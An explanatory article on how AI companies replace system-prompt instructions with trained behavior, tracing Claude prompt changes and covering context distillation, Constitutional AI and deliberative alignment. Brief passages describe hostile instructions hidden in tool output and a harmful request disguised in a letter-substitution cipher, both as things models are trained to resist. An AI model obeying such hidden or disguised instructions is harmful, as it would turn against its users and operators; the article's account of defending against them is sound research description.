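# Moving assistant behavior from system prompts into model weights

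## Where an assistant's behavior is set

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude is built on a large language model, a program that continues the text it is given. The company behind the assistant has two main ways to steer it. It can send the model written instructions, called the system prompt, with every conversation, or it can train the model to behave as wanted without them. In 2025 and 2026, companies removed some of these instructions because newer models no longer needed them. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports the best-known example, a cut of over 80% to the system prompt of the company's coding agent, Claude Code.

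### Tokens, weights and training

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text: a common word, part of a rarer word, a punctuation mark. For Claude a token comes to about 3.5 characters of English, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, so the reply grows one token at a time. The quantity the model computes is

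P(next token | context, weights)

A company that edits a prompt changes the context, which is the text the model is processing at that moment. Training instead changes the weights, the numbers inside the model.

The context window is the maximum size of the context. On Anthropic's larger current models, it is a million tokens, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick* according to Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists what counts toward the limit: the system prompt, tool definitions, every earlier message, and the reply itself. A system prompt of a few thousand words is therefore rarely too long to fit. But the model's accuracy and recall get worse as the context fills, which Anthropic calls context rot, so a company still has a reason to keep instructions short.

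Training sets the weights in two stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across a very large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the token that came next more probable. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token, so it is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred. Reducing the average penalty leaves a great deal of knowledge in the weights, but it doesn't produce an assistant, because a purely pretrained model continues documents and is not much good at answering questions or following instructions.

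Post-training sets an assistant's behavior. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, describes the two standard methods, which are training on curated pairs of instructions and responses, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank alternative replies and the training shifts the model toward the kind they rank higher. Both methods change the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so a company can't remove a habit from the weights the way it can delete a paragraph from a prompt. Lin counts the idea that post-training adds a removable filter over a neutral core as one of the six misconceptions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also credits post-training with a growing share of recent gains in what models can do, though it includes under that term extra computing power used when the model answers, which doesn't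 change the weights.

The company freezes the weights after training, so conversations do not change them. When an assistant seems to remember a user from last week, the product has saved a note and put it back into the context.

### What happens when a user sends a message

The program a person types into is a harness, the software that assembles the model's input, runs its tools and feeds back the results. Anthropic writes in its documentation, "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." With each message, the harness joins texts from several authors into one long input and sends it to the model.

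Anthropic's *Explore the context window* describes a simulated Claude Code session with illustrative token counts, which predate the big cut to the system prompt. The system prompt takes 4,200 tokens. A file of project conventions, written by the user's team, takes 1,800. Notes that the model saved in earlier sessions take 680, and one-line descriptions of the available skills take 450. (A skill is a file of instructions for one sort of task. The harness loads the full file only when a task calls for it.) Smaller items, such as the user's general preferences and the names of connected tools, add another 720. That makes 7,850 tokens before the user has typed anything. The user's request to fix a login bug then adds 45 tokens, about 0.6% of what the model receives.

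Some harnesses assemble even the system prompt at runtime. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, a coding agent that keeps its instructions in separate sections, each with a condition attached. At startup, the agent checks each condition against the user's environment, drops the sections that don't apply, and joins the rest in order of priority. Two people running the same agent may therefore get different system prompts.

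The harness sends all of this again on every turn because the model has no other access to what came before. Providers save work by caching, which means reusing the computation for opening text that has not changed since the last request. This makes the repeated text cheaper, but the text still takes up the same room in the context window. An instruction in the system prompt is therefore present for every reply, and the company or developer pays for it each time.

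When these texts conflict, the model needs an order of precedence. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* ranks system instructions above user messages because they come from the application's operator. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* places a similar ranking, the Chain of Command, at the core of the Model Spec, the company's published account of how its models should behave. The ranking depends on training, since the system prompt and user message both reach the model as text in one context window. According to Anthropic, most of its current models accept a system message placed right after a tool's output, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 may treat the same message as untrusted and ignore it, because they were trained to resist hostile instructions hidden in tool output. The same instruction can therefore work on one model and fail on another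 whose weights were trained differently.

### Reminders, classifiers and settings

Besides the system prompt and the weights, replies are shaped by reminders that harnesses insert partway through a conversation. Claude Code adds one when a file changes on disk and another with the credit line to include in commits. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns users that if Claude follows a rule they never wrote, such as naming itself as co-author of a commit, the rule may have come from a reminder. Someone who looked only at the system prompt could easily mistake that habit for a result of training.

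Classifiers are separate AI systems that check requests or actions and can block them. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (attempts to train a competing model on Claude's answers). When a classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable 5, and the user gets a notice. At launch this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to approved organizations, is the same underlying model with some of the safeguards lifted. A question about a software vulnerability could therefore be answered by that model for a Mythos 5 customer but by Opus 4.8 for a Fable 5 customer. Anthropic's product page for *Claude Fable 5.2* still describes the fallback, and lets teams with legitimate work in the affected fields apply for adjusted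 safeguards.

Product settings also shape an assistant's behavior. The harness turns some of them, such as a preferred writing style, into extra instructions. Others change how the model runs, such as the effort level, which controls how much it reasons before it answers. Permission settings belong to the software around the model. In Claude Code's manual mode, the harness holds back file edits and shell commands until the user approves them.

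### The Fable 5 core prompt of June 9, 2026

Anthropic's Claude apps send a system prompt at the start of every conversation. Anthropic's *System prompts* states that updates to this prompt do not apply to the API, the interface through which developers call the model from their own software. Anthropic publishes only the core prompt, and leaves out the blocks for particular features and tools that follow it. The software developer Willison (2026) came across this omission while questioning the model for *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*.

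The published system prompt for Claude Fable 5 is a good example. It is dated June 9, 2026, and Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), a page from the Russian edition of the company's documentation, reproduces it in English. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026), a study of 407 system prompts, gives its length as 2,677 words; a copy of the fuller prompt that outsiders had extracted was several times longer. Labeled tags divide the text into blocks. Most of it describes Claude in the third person ("Claude avoids", "Claude can"), and only the rules on child safety rely on capitals for emphasis.

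| Kind of content | An example, in paraphrase |
|---|---|
| Product facts | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. |
| Facts about dates | Claude's reliable knowledge ends in January 2026. |
| Refusal rules | Claude does not work on malicious code, even for an educational purpose. |
| Tone and formatting rules | Claude never uses bullet points when it declines a task. |
| Wellbeing rules | Claude does not name a mental-health diagnosis that the person has not disclosed. |
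| Notices about reminders | Anthropic may attach a reminder to the user's message in a long conversation. |

The sorting is rough. The blocks on political evenhandedness and on how to take criticism fit none of the rows well. Under the first, the assistant gives the best case that a position's defenders would make, followed by opposing views. Some lines serve two purposes. One wellbeing rule is to send people with eating disorders to the National Alliance for Eating Disorders helpline instead of NEDA's, because NEDA's has closed permanently. This rule is about care, but it also depends on helpline information that could change again.

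The kinds also differ in whether training could replace them. The app replaces a placeholder in the prompt with the current date and time, which training can't put into the weights. Training also can't supply later news about the product. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of US export controls, and restored it on July 1. A later Claude prompt that Willison (2026) quoted describes those events and adds that Claude "knows about them only from this notice". The rule about bullet points, however, doesn't change over time, so a model could in principle follow it without any instruction.

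### Editable text and trained weights

A system prompt is text that anyone who has it can read, and an employee can rewrite a line of it in minutes without changing the weights. Willison found in Anthropic's archive that the company released Claude Haiku 4.5 with one core prompt in October 2025 and revised that prompt in January 2026 without releasing a new version of the model. Anthropic also edits prompts when it releases new models. Fable 5.1 replaced Fable 5 in the apps less than three months after Fable 5's June prompt. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) compares the two prompts and shows that Anthropic loosened the rule against lists and deleted a passage saying that Claude never asks people to keep talking to it. A reader can see both changes in the text, even without knowing the reason for either.

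An engineer cannot look up a trained habit in a model's weights the way they can look up an instruction in a system prompt. To change the habit, they have to train the model further and then test what else changed. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey of how AI systems store what they learn, likewise describes anything written into a model's parameters as hard to modify or remove precisely without side effects.

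System prompts and weights also differ in which products they affect. A line in the Claude apps' prompt has no effect on a developer who calls the same model through the API, because that developer's requests do not contain it. Fable 5's rule on malicious code includes this limit in its wording, since it lets Claude explain that such work "isn't permitted in claude.ai". Behavior in the weights affects every product that uses the model, including products whose makers would have preferred different behavior.

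*From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) describes prompting as a search within the set of behaviors that a fixed model can produce given a suitable prompt, and further training as a change to that set. On this account, a prompt can select an ability the model already has but can't supply a missing one. The two methods can also be combined, because a newly trained model still needs a prompt for each task, and a developer can use that prompt to ask for something other than the trained default.

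## When a deleted instruction has been trained into the model, and when it has not

Companies sometimes delete a line from a system prompt because they have trained the new model to behave as the line instructed. They also delete lines for several other reasons, and a diff (a line-by-line comparison of two versions of a text) shows the deletion but not the reason for it.

### Internalized behavior and four other explanations

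An internalized behavior is one that used to need an instruction and now appears without it because of training. To be exact, three conditions have to hold:

1. The older model did not reliably behave this way without the instruction.
2. The newer model does, with no such instruction anywhere in its context.
3. The company trained the newer model toward this behavior in particular, and that training made the difference.

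Without the requirement of targeted training, every improvement would count, since anything a model does unprompted comes from its weights in some way.

The older model may also never have needed the instruction. Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, compares system prompts to warning signs, which hint that somebody once did the stupid thing, and suggests that a prompt can often be read as a list of what the model used to do. That is a good rule of thumb, but a company can also add a rule as a precaution, and then outsiders can't learn anything about training from its deletion.

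General improvement is the alternative most easily confused with internalization. A model that reasons better, or is better at working out what a user wants, may no longer need an instruction even if nobody trained it on that behavior specifically.

The company may also have moved the instruction to a skill, a tool description or a prompt block that it does not publish, as seems to have happened with Claude's rules for ending abusive conversations. The core prompt also has several versions. For its current models, Anthropic publishes the version used in some chats with web search turned off, so a line missing from it could still be in another version.

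Sometimes a company deletes an instruction because it no longer wants the behavior, so it has no reason to train that behavior into the model. Breunig (2025), in *Claude's System Prompt Changes Reveal Anthropic's Priorities*, compares the prompts of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4. Under the older prompt, Claude offered to search the web when a search might help but the need wasn't obvious, whereas under the newer one it searches immediately if the topic is time-sensitive.

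Finally, some lines state facts. Once a fact appears often enough in the text used for pretraining, the model can supply it unaided.

| Why the instruction went | The new model without it | What would confirm the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Training on this behavior | Behaves as the instruction required | Training records that name the behavior as a target |
| Better general ability or judgment | Behaves as the instruction required | Training records with no such target |
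| Move to another layer | Behaves as required until a tester removes the other text too | The same rule in a skill, tool description or other prompt block |
| Change of policy | May behave differently, and the company accepts this | A statement by the company, or a new rule that contradicts the old one |
| Fact now in the training data | States the fact correctly | Correct answers about the fact with no prompt at all |

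More than one explanation can hold for the same deletion, and for a large cut to a prompt several probably do.

### Three measurements and an invented example

To find out whether a model needs an instruction, someone has to run the model without it and count what happens. The test needs three rates for the unwanted behavior:

- a, the rate in the old model without the instruction
- b, the rate in the old model with the instruction
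- c, the rate in the new model without the instruction

The tester keeps the user messages and the rest of the context the same in all three conditions. The instruction has to be absent from every layer, including skills and reminders, or c will look better than it should.

Here is an invented example. An assistant has a habit of ending its replies with a needless offer of more help. The old model does this in 40% of replies without an instruction and in 5% with one. The new model does it in 6% without one. The instruction therefore cut the rate by 35 percentage points, and the new model achieves a cut of 34 points on its own. As a fraction of the instruction's effect, that is

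(a − c) / (a − b) = 34 / 35 ≈ 97%

The remaining difference, between 5% and 6%, may be due to chance. With 1,000 replies in each condition, the margin of error on that difference is about two points either way. Having an 80% chance of detecting a real one-point difference would require about 8,000 replies per condition. That wouldn't be worth the effort for closing offers, but it might be for replies to people who talk about suicide, where one point could matter a great deal.

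If the old model had instead shown the habit in only 6% of replies without the instruction, the instruction would have had little effect. If the new model showed it in 38%, the habit would still be in the weights, and the company either moved the rule, stopped caring about it or deleted it too soon. Another useful test is to run the new model *with* the old instruction. If the rate then fell to 1%, the instruction would still be useful, and the company would have given up a small benefit for a shorter prompt.

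Suppose two companies obtain the same three rates, 40%, 5% and 6%. One collected thousands of replies with needless closing offers and trained its model to prefer versions without them. The other did nothing about closing offers, but its model got better at judging when an answer is complete. Although the rates are the same, only the first company's model has internalized the behavior in the strict sense.

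A tester could also check similar habits, such as needless apologies. If closing offers became rare while apologies stayed common, targeted training would be a more likely cause. This is weak evidence, though, because training on one habit can also change similar ones, and general improvement can affect some habits more than others.

Only the developer's training records could show whether it trained the model on a deleted instruction. These are the example replies, the grading criteria and the list of faults that the training was supposed to fix. They would show only what the developer aimed at. To measure how much the targeted examples contributed, it would have to train a second model without them. Public descriptions of training are much more general. Anthropic describes the post-training of Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, by its goal of producing an effective assistant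 whose behavior fits the values in Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how the company intends Claude to behave. A reader can't tell from that whether the company trained on a particular deleted rule.

### Letter counting and hackneyed imagery

Claude 3.7's system prompt contained instructions for several tasks that language models were known to get wrong. Willison (2025) quotes three of these instructions. When asked to count the letters in a word, Claude was supposed to number them one by one before answering. It was also supposed to quote every constraint from the person's message before answering a classic puzzle, in case the puzzle was a new variant, and to avoid "hackneyed imagery" and predictable rhyme schemes in poetry.

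Language models have trouble counting letters because they receive text as tokens, and a word such as "strawberry" may reach them as one or two tokens with no separate letters. Writing the letters out one at a time avoids this problem.

Breunig had suspected that such lines were hotfixes, short instructions that correct a fault in a released model until the company finds a more robust solution. The Claude 4 prompt seemed to confirm this, because all of these lines were gone. Breunig then asked the new model how many R's there are in "strawberry", and it answered correctly. Breunig concluded that Anthropic had "almost certainly" addressed the old faults in post-training, through reinforcement learning.

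One correct answer is very little evidence about how often a model succeeds. A model that miscounts letters half the time would still pass a single check half the time. If a model gives n correct answers in a row, the highest error rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 95% for one answer and about 1% for 300.

The choice of question further weakens the check. By 2025 the strawberry question was a famous joke about chatbots, so Claude 4 could have learned the answer from text about the joke without getting better at counting. Counting letters in random strings would have been a better test. There is also no figure for Claude 3.7 without its instruction, so the size of the original problem is unknown. Breunig reports no check of the poetry, which would take more work because someone has to decide what counts as hackneyed.

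The answer also depends on which behavior the tester is looking for. The old instruction told the model to number the letters so that it would count them correctly. A new model might count correctly without visibly numbering anything. Anthropic would presumably be satisfied, but the model would not have internalized the procedure in the prompt.

Still, Anthropic removed the whole group of instructions when it released newly trained models, as one would expect if its staff no longer saw the faults. So Claude 4 quite likely didn't need the instructions. The claim that reinforcement learning on these particular faults was the reason is a reasonable guess, but there is much less evidence for it.

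### Facts with dates: the president and the export controls

Anthropic's prompt for Claude Opus 4.6, dated February 5, 2026, stated that Donald Trump had won the 2024 election and was the current president. Anthropic left this out of the prompt for Opus 4.7, dated April 16. *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) explains that Opus 4.6 had learned about Trump's false claim to have won in 2020 and, given its knowledge cutoff (the date after which a model's knowledge is no longer reliable), would otherwise deny that he was president. Willison connects the deletion with Opus 4.7's later cutoff of January 2026.

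This is probably right, but the dates don't fit the explanation neatly. In Anthropic's published archive of prompts, Opus 4.6 has a stated cutoff of the end of May 2025, four months after the inauguration, so its training data should already have covered the fact. Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose prompt is dated only twelve days later, has a cutoff of August 2025 and no line about the president.

A likely reason is that a fact enters the training data gradually, because people keep writing about an event for years. A model whose training text stops four months after an inauguration was trained on far more text in which somebody else is president. Or Anthropic may have carried the line over from an older prompt without checking whether Opus 4.6 still needed it. Asking both models who is president, through the API and with no system prompt, would help to decide between these explanations.

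In either case, pretraining on more recent text is enough to make this kind of line unnecessary, and nobody has to train a behavior. Anthropic also kept the general rule that goes with the fact, so under the Opus 4.7 prompt, Claude still gives its most recent information about elected officials and adds that it may be out of date.

The notice about export controls in the Claude Opus 5 prompt is the opposite case. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) shows it in the first Opus 5 prompt, dated July 24, 2026. The model's reliable knowledge ends in May and the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came in June, so Opus 5 could not have learned about the suspension from text gathered up to its cutoff. Willison (2026) reads the notice as an attempt to stop Claude from giving wrong answers about the episode.

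The notice also contains instructions for Claude to confirm the events matter-of-factly, treat the export controls like any other current political topic, and look for newer information if it can search. Training could replace these instructions, and a model can learn evenhandedness on political topics in general.

Training on newer data doesn't fully explain why Claude Fable 5.1's September prompt has no notice about the suspension. Anthropic lists the model's knowledge cutoff as June 2026, so the model could have learned about the suspension in training and no longer needed the notice. But the most useful fact is that Anthropic restored access, which didn't happen until July 1, after the cutoff.

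Opus 4.7 doesn't fit at all. Its knowledge cutoff is January 2026, five months before the suspension. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) shows that the company rewrote the model's prompt on October 30 and November 9 without including the notice either time. Opus 4.7 therefore has no information about the suspension unless it searches or someone mentions it. Anthropic presumably decided that users of an older model would rarely ask.

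### The deleted rules on reliance

The Fable 5 prompt of June 2026 contained a paragraph meant to keep people from relying too much on Claude. In it, Anthropic wrote that Claude never thanks someone merely for reaching out, never asks them to keep talking, and avoids repeating that it is willing to continue. The paragraph also included a reminder that people sometimes need to find support elsewhere. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the German page for the September prompt, contains none of this, and the company gave no reason for the deletion.

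Breunig guesses that the paragraph was deleted because its rules, at best, made Claude end conversations too abruptly or, at worst, led people to use Claude less. Either would mean the policy had changed. A third possibility is that the model had learned in training not to try to keep users talking, and so no longer needed the paragraph.

The rule's history across other Claude models makes any simple explanation harder to believe. The table follows this rule and three others through seven prompts, each the first that Anthropic published for the model. The Opus 4.8 column comes from Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Opus 4.8* (2026).

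| Rule | Opus 4.6 (Feb.) | Sonnet 4.6 (Feb.) | Opus 4.7 (Apr.) | Opus 4.8 (May) | Fable 5 (June) | Opus 5 (July) | Fable 5.1 (Sept.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not encourage reliance | no | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Avoids "genuinely" and "honestly" | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| No actions in asterisks unless asked | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| Lets a user end the chat | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

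Anthropic removed the rule against writing stage directions in asterisks, such as a smile or a nod, in April and did not restore it, as we would expect if the model had internalized the rule. The reliance rules, however, have disappeared and returned. Anthropic could have trained Opus 4.7 to do without them and then found that Opus 4.8 needed them again, or it could have changed its policy more than once. It may also have drafted the prompts for different models from different starting texts, in which case some of the gaps mean very little.

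The rule about "genuinely" and "honestly" shows that the need for an instruction can return. When Anthropic dropped it for Opus 4.7, Willison wrote that this was presumably because the new model no longer misbehaved in the same way. That may well be true of Opus 4.7, since Anthropic rewrote the model's prompt twice in the autumn and never put the rule back. But a version of it returned in Opus 4.8's prompt, six weeks after Opus 4.7's release. Breunig explains its appearance in Fable 5.1 by saying that the habit was hard to train out, or that someone reported it too late. A company that has trained a behavior into one model may have to do so again for the next.

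A deletion can also be reversed while the model stays the same. The Opus 4.8 prompt had a rule against reflective listening that amplifies a person's distress, and another against asking safety-assessment questions in a suspected mental health crisis. Anthropic left both out of the Opus 5 prompt in July but had restored them by October 30, so their absence in July probably did not mean that Opus 5 had absorbed them.

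There is direct evidence that the system prompt for the earlier Fable 5 made up for something the weights lacked. Anthropic reported in its assessment of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that the model had become somewhat worse in conversations about suicide and self-harm, and that updates to the claude.ai system prompt had largely dealt with the problem.

Fable 5.1's system prompt keeps the rule that Claude respects a user's wish to end the conversation. This counts a little against the most cynical reading of the deletion, but the rule doesn't cover users who haven't said they want to leave, and Claude could still invite them to stay. To find out whether the weights now prevent this, a tester could run the same conversations with lonely users on Fable 5 with and without the deleted paragraph, and on Fable 5.1 without it, and count the invitations. Even if Fable 5.1 gave few invitations, the test would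 not show whether Anthropic had trained for that.

### What the Claude Code cuts are evidence of

Anthropic says it cut rules from Claude Code's system prompt because newer models have better judgment and can handle many decisions without explicit rules. It does not mention training models on the deleted rules, so the cuts don't prove that it moved a large set of rules into the weights.

Its main example is a rule about comments, the notes in code for human readers. The old prompt had Claude write no comments by default, and never more than one short line. It also ruled out planning documents unless the user asked for them. Anthropic knew that the comment rule was wrong for some requests, since very complex code may need a longer explanation, but older models wrote so many incorrect comments that it used the rule anyway. The new prompt has Claude match the surrounding code's comment density,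 naming and idioms.

If Anthropic had trained the old rule into Claude, Claude would now write almost no code comments unprompted. Anthropic now wants comments that suit the codebase, and it still uses an instruction to get them. A short, general instruction now works where a strict one used to be necessary, which is consistent with Claude having better judgment. But the policy has also changed, because Anthropic no longer wants the same behavior.

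Anthropic moved other parts of the old prompt elsewhere. It put guidance on code review and verification into skills, and kept instructions for using tools in the tool descriptions, which already contained some of them. It also found that some of its rules conflicted. In records of its staff using Claude Code, a single request could contain both an instruction to leave suitable documentation and an instruction not to add comments, and the model had to work out which one to follow. Removing one of two conflicting rules can help even if the model has learned nothing new.

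Anthropic reports no measurable loss on its coding evaluations after the cut. This is good evidence that the new models do not need most of the old text for the tasks those evaluations cover. It is much weaker evidence about any single rule, and weakest about the rare disasters that some early rules were meant to prevent, such as deleting a user's files. If a model wrongly deleted files in one session out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 sessions would miss the problem about nine times in ten.

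An instruction can also become harmful as models improve. In the Fable 5 prompt, Anthropic suggested using one tool call to search the web for a single fact, three to five for a medium task, and five to ten for deeper research. In Fable 5.1, it replaced these numbers with advice to use as many calls as the answer needs and no more. Breunig suspects that Claude had been following the numbers too literally, and suggests that it can now manage without them because of better judgment, heavy post-training on search, or both. Breunig also describes a user, Mike Taylor, whose instructions for making slides gave terrible results with Fable until he deleted a good part of them.

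## How training replaces an instruction

The most direct way to make an instruction unnecessary is context distillation. An engineer runs the model with the instruction in its prompt, collects the answers, and then trains the model to give the same answers without the instruction. Other methods use a written rule to correct or score the model's answers, and in practice companies combine several methods.

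### Context distillation

Anthropic researchers introduced the method in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai et al., 2021). Their language models had only been pretrained, so the researchers made them act as assistants by putting 14 invented conversations, 4,600 words in all, before every real one. The assistant in these conversations was always polite, helpful and accurate. The prompt worked, but it probably took up well over half of the 8,192 tokens the models could process at once.

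Training on the text of the prompt would not have had the same effect. Askell and colleagues illustrate this with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with the list in its context predicts that 64 comes next. Fine-tuning the model on the list (further training on a small, chosen set of texts) makes such lists more probable in general, but doesn't make the model start its next text with 64. Similarly, a model trained on the sentence "do not use bullet points" gets better at predicting that sentence but doesn't necessarily learn to obey it.

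Context distillation compares two sets of probabilities. *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (2023) gives the quantity to minimize, which in slightly simpler notation is

L = average over inputs x of D_KL( P(y | prompt, x) ‖ P_new(y | x) )

Here x is an input such as a user's message, y is a possible answer, P is the original model and P_new is the model in training. The model with the prompt is the teacher and the one without it is the student, though both start with the same weights. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

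D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) ln( P(y) / Q(y) )

It is zero when the two sets are identical and positive otherwise.

Take the assistant with the needless closing offers again, and suppose that it has only two possible answers to some question, one without an offer and one with. With the instruction in its prompt, the teacher gives these answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The student, without the instruction, starts at 0.4 and 0.6. The divergence is

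0.9 ln(0.9 / 0.4) + 0.1 ln(0.1 / 0.6) ≈ 0.73 − 0.18 = 0.55 nats

(A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms.) Training adjusts the weights to reduce the divergence. When the student reaches 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is about 0.04, and at 0.9 and 0.1 it is zero. The student still makes a needless offer in one answer out of ten, because the teacher did and improving on the teacher would increase the divergence.

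A real model has far too many possible answers to list, so the training compares the two models' probabilities token by token.

In Askell and colleagues' tests, distillation kept most of the prompt's effect. Their larger distilled models produced about as little toxic text as the prompted ones. Contractors who talked to both versions preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference, and the researchers took this as weak evidence that distillation had lost something.

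Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, measured a larger loss on a harder test. The teacher's prompt contained a task description, two good examples and two bad ones, while the student saw only the raw input. The researchers had a model write the practice inputs, so they needed no human answers. Across ten tasks, the teacher scored 43.4 on a measure of overlap with reference answers. The student scored 9.0 before distillation, since nothing told it which task to do, and 34.7 afterwards. Distillation recovered 25.7 of the 34.4 points the prompt had added, or about 75%. The student also processed 11 times fewer tokens than the teacher.

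### Training on the student's own answers

In these early experiments, the student learned from text that it had not written. In use, however, a model continues its own text. If it picks a word early on that the teacher would never have picked, it has to continue from a context that its training did not cover, and its errors can accumulate.

In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) have the student write the answers instead, without seeing the prompt. The teacher, which does see the prompt, then computes a probability for each token in the student's answer, and training makes the student less likely to produce tokens that the teacher rates as unlikely. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) sets the formulas for the two approaches side by side, and they differ only in which model writes the answers. Ye and colleagues also swap the two sides of the divergence.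 In the example above, the swapped version starts at 0.75 nats and also falls to zero. It mostly penalizes the student for answers that the teacher would rarely give, and penalizes it less for dropping some of the teacher's less common answers.

They tested this on system prompts that other researchers had optimized for two tasks: answering multiple-choice medical questions and deciding whether a short text breaks safety rules. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The number after each model's name is its size in billions of weights.

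| Model | Task | No prompt | With prompt | Distilled on teacher's answers | Distilled on student's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Medical | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Medical | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Medical | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Safety | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safety | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
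| Qwen2.5 7B | Safety | 69.1 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 78.1 |

The distilled models beat the prompted ones every time, which is odd for a method that aims to copy the prompted model. A likely reason is that the training questions came from the same datasets as the test questions, so the distilled models were also trained on the task itself. Without the prompt, Llama 3.2 3B scored 30.7%, which is worse than guessing on a yes-or-no question. It was probably often failing to answer in the expected form, which almost any training on the task would have fixed. With 500 test questions per task, each figure has a margin of error of about four points, so the smaller gaps between the last two columns may be due to chance.

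Each of these prompts also covers a single task with a checkable answer. The results are good evidence that a company can distill a narrow prompt into a small model without losing accuracy on that task. They are much weaker evidence about a broad prompt like the Fable 5 core prompt, whose rules range from eating disorders to political topics and mostly don't have checkable answers.

Distillation also needs a separate training run for each new text, which *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) describes as too slow for interactive use. One alternative takes less compute and leaves the model's weights unchanged. *Learning a Single Token to Replace Long System Prompts in LLMs* (2025) replaces the whole prompt with one artificial token, whose numerical values are learned in training. But that token still has to be in the context every time, so the model has not internalized the prompt.

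### Constitutional AI

Context distillation assumes that the model behaves well once it has the prompt. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) instead used written principles to correct the model's answers after it gave them.

The researchers began with a model trained with human feedback to be helpful, but not to be harmless, and gave it prompts meant to provoke harmful replies. When a user asked for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, for example, the model recommended an app. The researchers then asked the model to criticize its reply and then rewrite it. The rewritten reply advised against hacking. Each pair of requests expressed one of 16 principles, picked at random, and the cycle ran four times for each of 182,831 prompts.

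Next, they fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten replies, without the criticisms or the principles. To keep the model useful, they mixed in helpful answers to 135,296 ordinary requests. This stage is close to context distillation, since one model writes the good answer with an instruction in its context and another learns to give that answer without the instruction.

The next stage was reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model wrote two replies to each harmful prompt, and another model picked the one that better fit a given principle. The researchers used these choices to train a preference model to score replies, then trained the assistant to write replies with high scores. Human raters still judged helpfulness.

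Crowdworkers who compared the finished models in conversation found the model trained on principles less harmful than models trained entirely on human feedback, at the same level of helpfulness. It also hardly ever dodged sensitive questions, unlike the company's earlier models, which often did.

Anthropic's researchers had previously started reinforcement learning from context-distilled models. Bai and colleagues dropped the distillation step because reinforcement learning improved the models so much more that distilling first made little difference. By the end of 2022, context distillation in its original form was no longer Anthropic's usual starting point, though the idea of generating answers with an instruction and then deleting the instruction came back later.

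### Deliberative alignment

In Constitutional AI the principles produce the training examples, but the final model never trains on their text. It has to pick up the rule from the examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches the text of the rule as well. OpenAI used it for its o-series models, which write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The procedure has four steps:

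1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It puts the relevant part of its safety policy into the system prompt, has the model reason about a request and answer it, and then deletes the system prompt from the record. A reward model that can read the policy filters out poor examples.
3. It fine-tunes the model on the remaining examples. Because the reasoning refers to the policy, the model learns the policy's content along with the answers.
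4. It continues with reinforcement learning, in which the same reward model scores new answers against the policy.

In OpenAI's example, a user writes in a simple letter-substitution cipher to ask for a payment method that the police can't trace, for use on a porn site. The o1 model decodes the message in its chain of thought, recalls that the policy forbids helping people break the law, and refuses. The prompt doesn't include the policy, so the model must be recalling the rule from its weights and reasoning about whether it applies, rather than only refusing out of habit.

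OpenAI reports that o1 did better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro both at refusing disguised harmful requests and at answering harmless requests that sound dangerous. But o1 was also better at reasoning than those models, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from deliberative alignment.

*STAR-1* (2025) is a more informative test here because it compares models before and after the training. Its researchers wrote a policy for each of eight safety categories, matched about 41,000 requests to the policies, and had a reasoning model answer them using the matching policies. They kept only the best 1,000 or so examples. Fine-tuning on those examples improved safety by an average of 40% across four benchmarks, while reasoning ability fell by about 1%.

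### Reinforcement learning with graders

Reinforcement learning needs a grader that can check whether an answer follows the instruction, but it doesn't need a teacher who can already follow it. The grader may be a program that compares the answer with a key, a preference model, or a language model with the written policy in its context.

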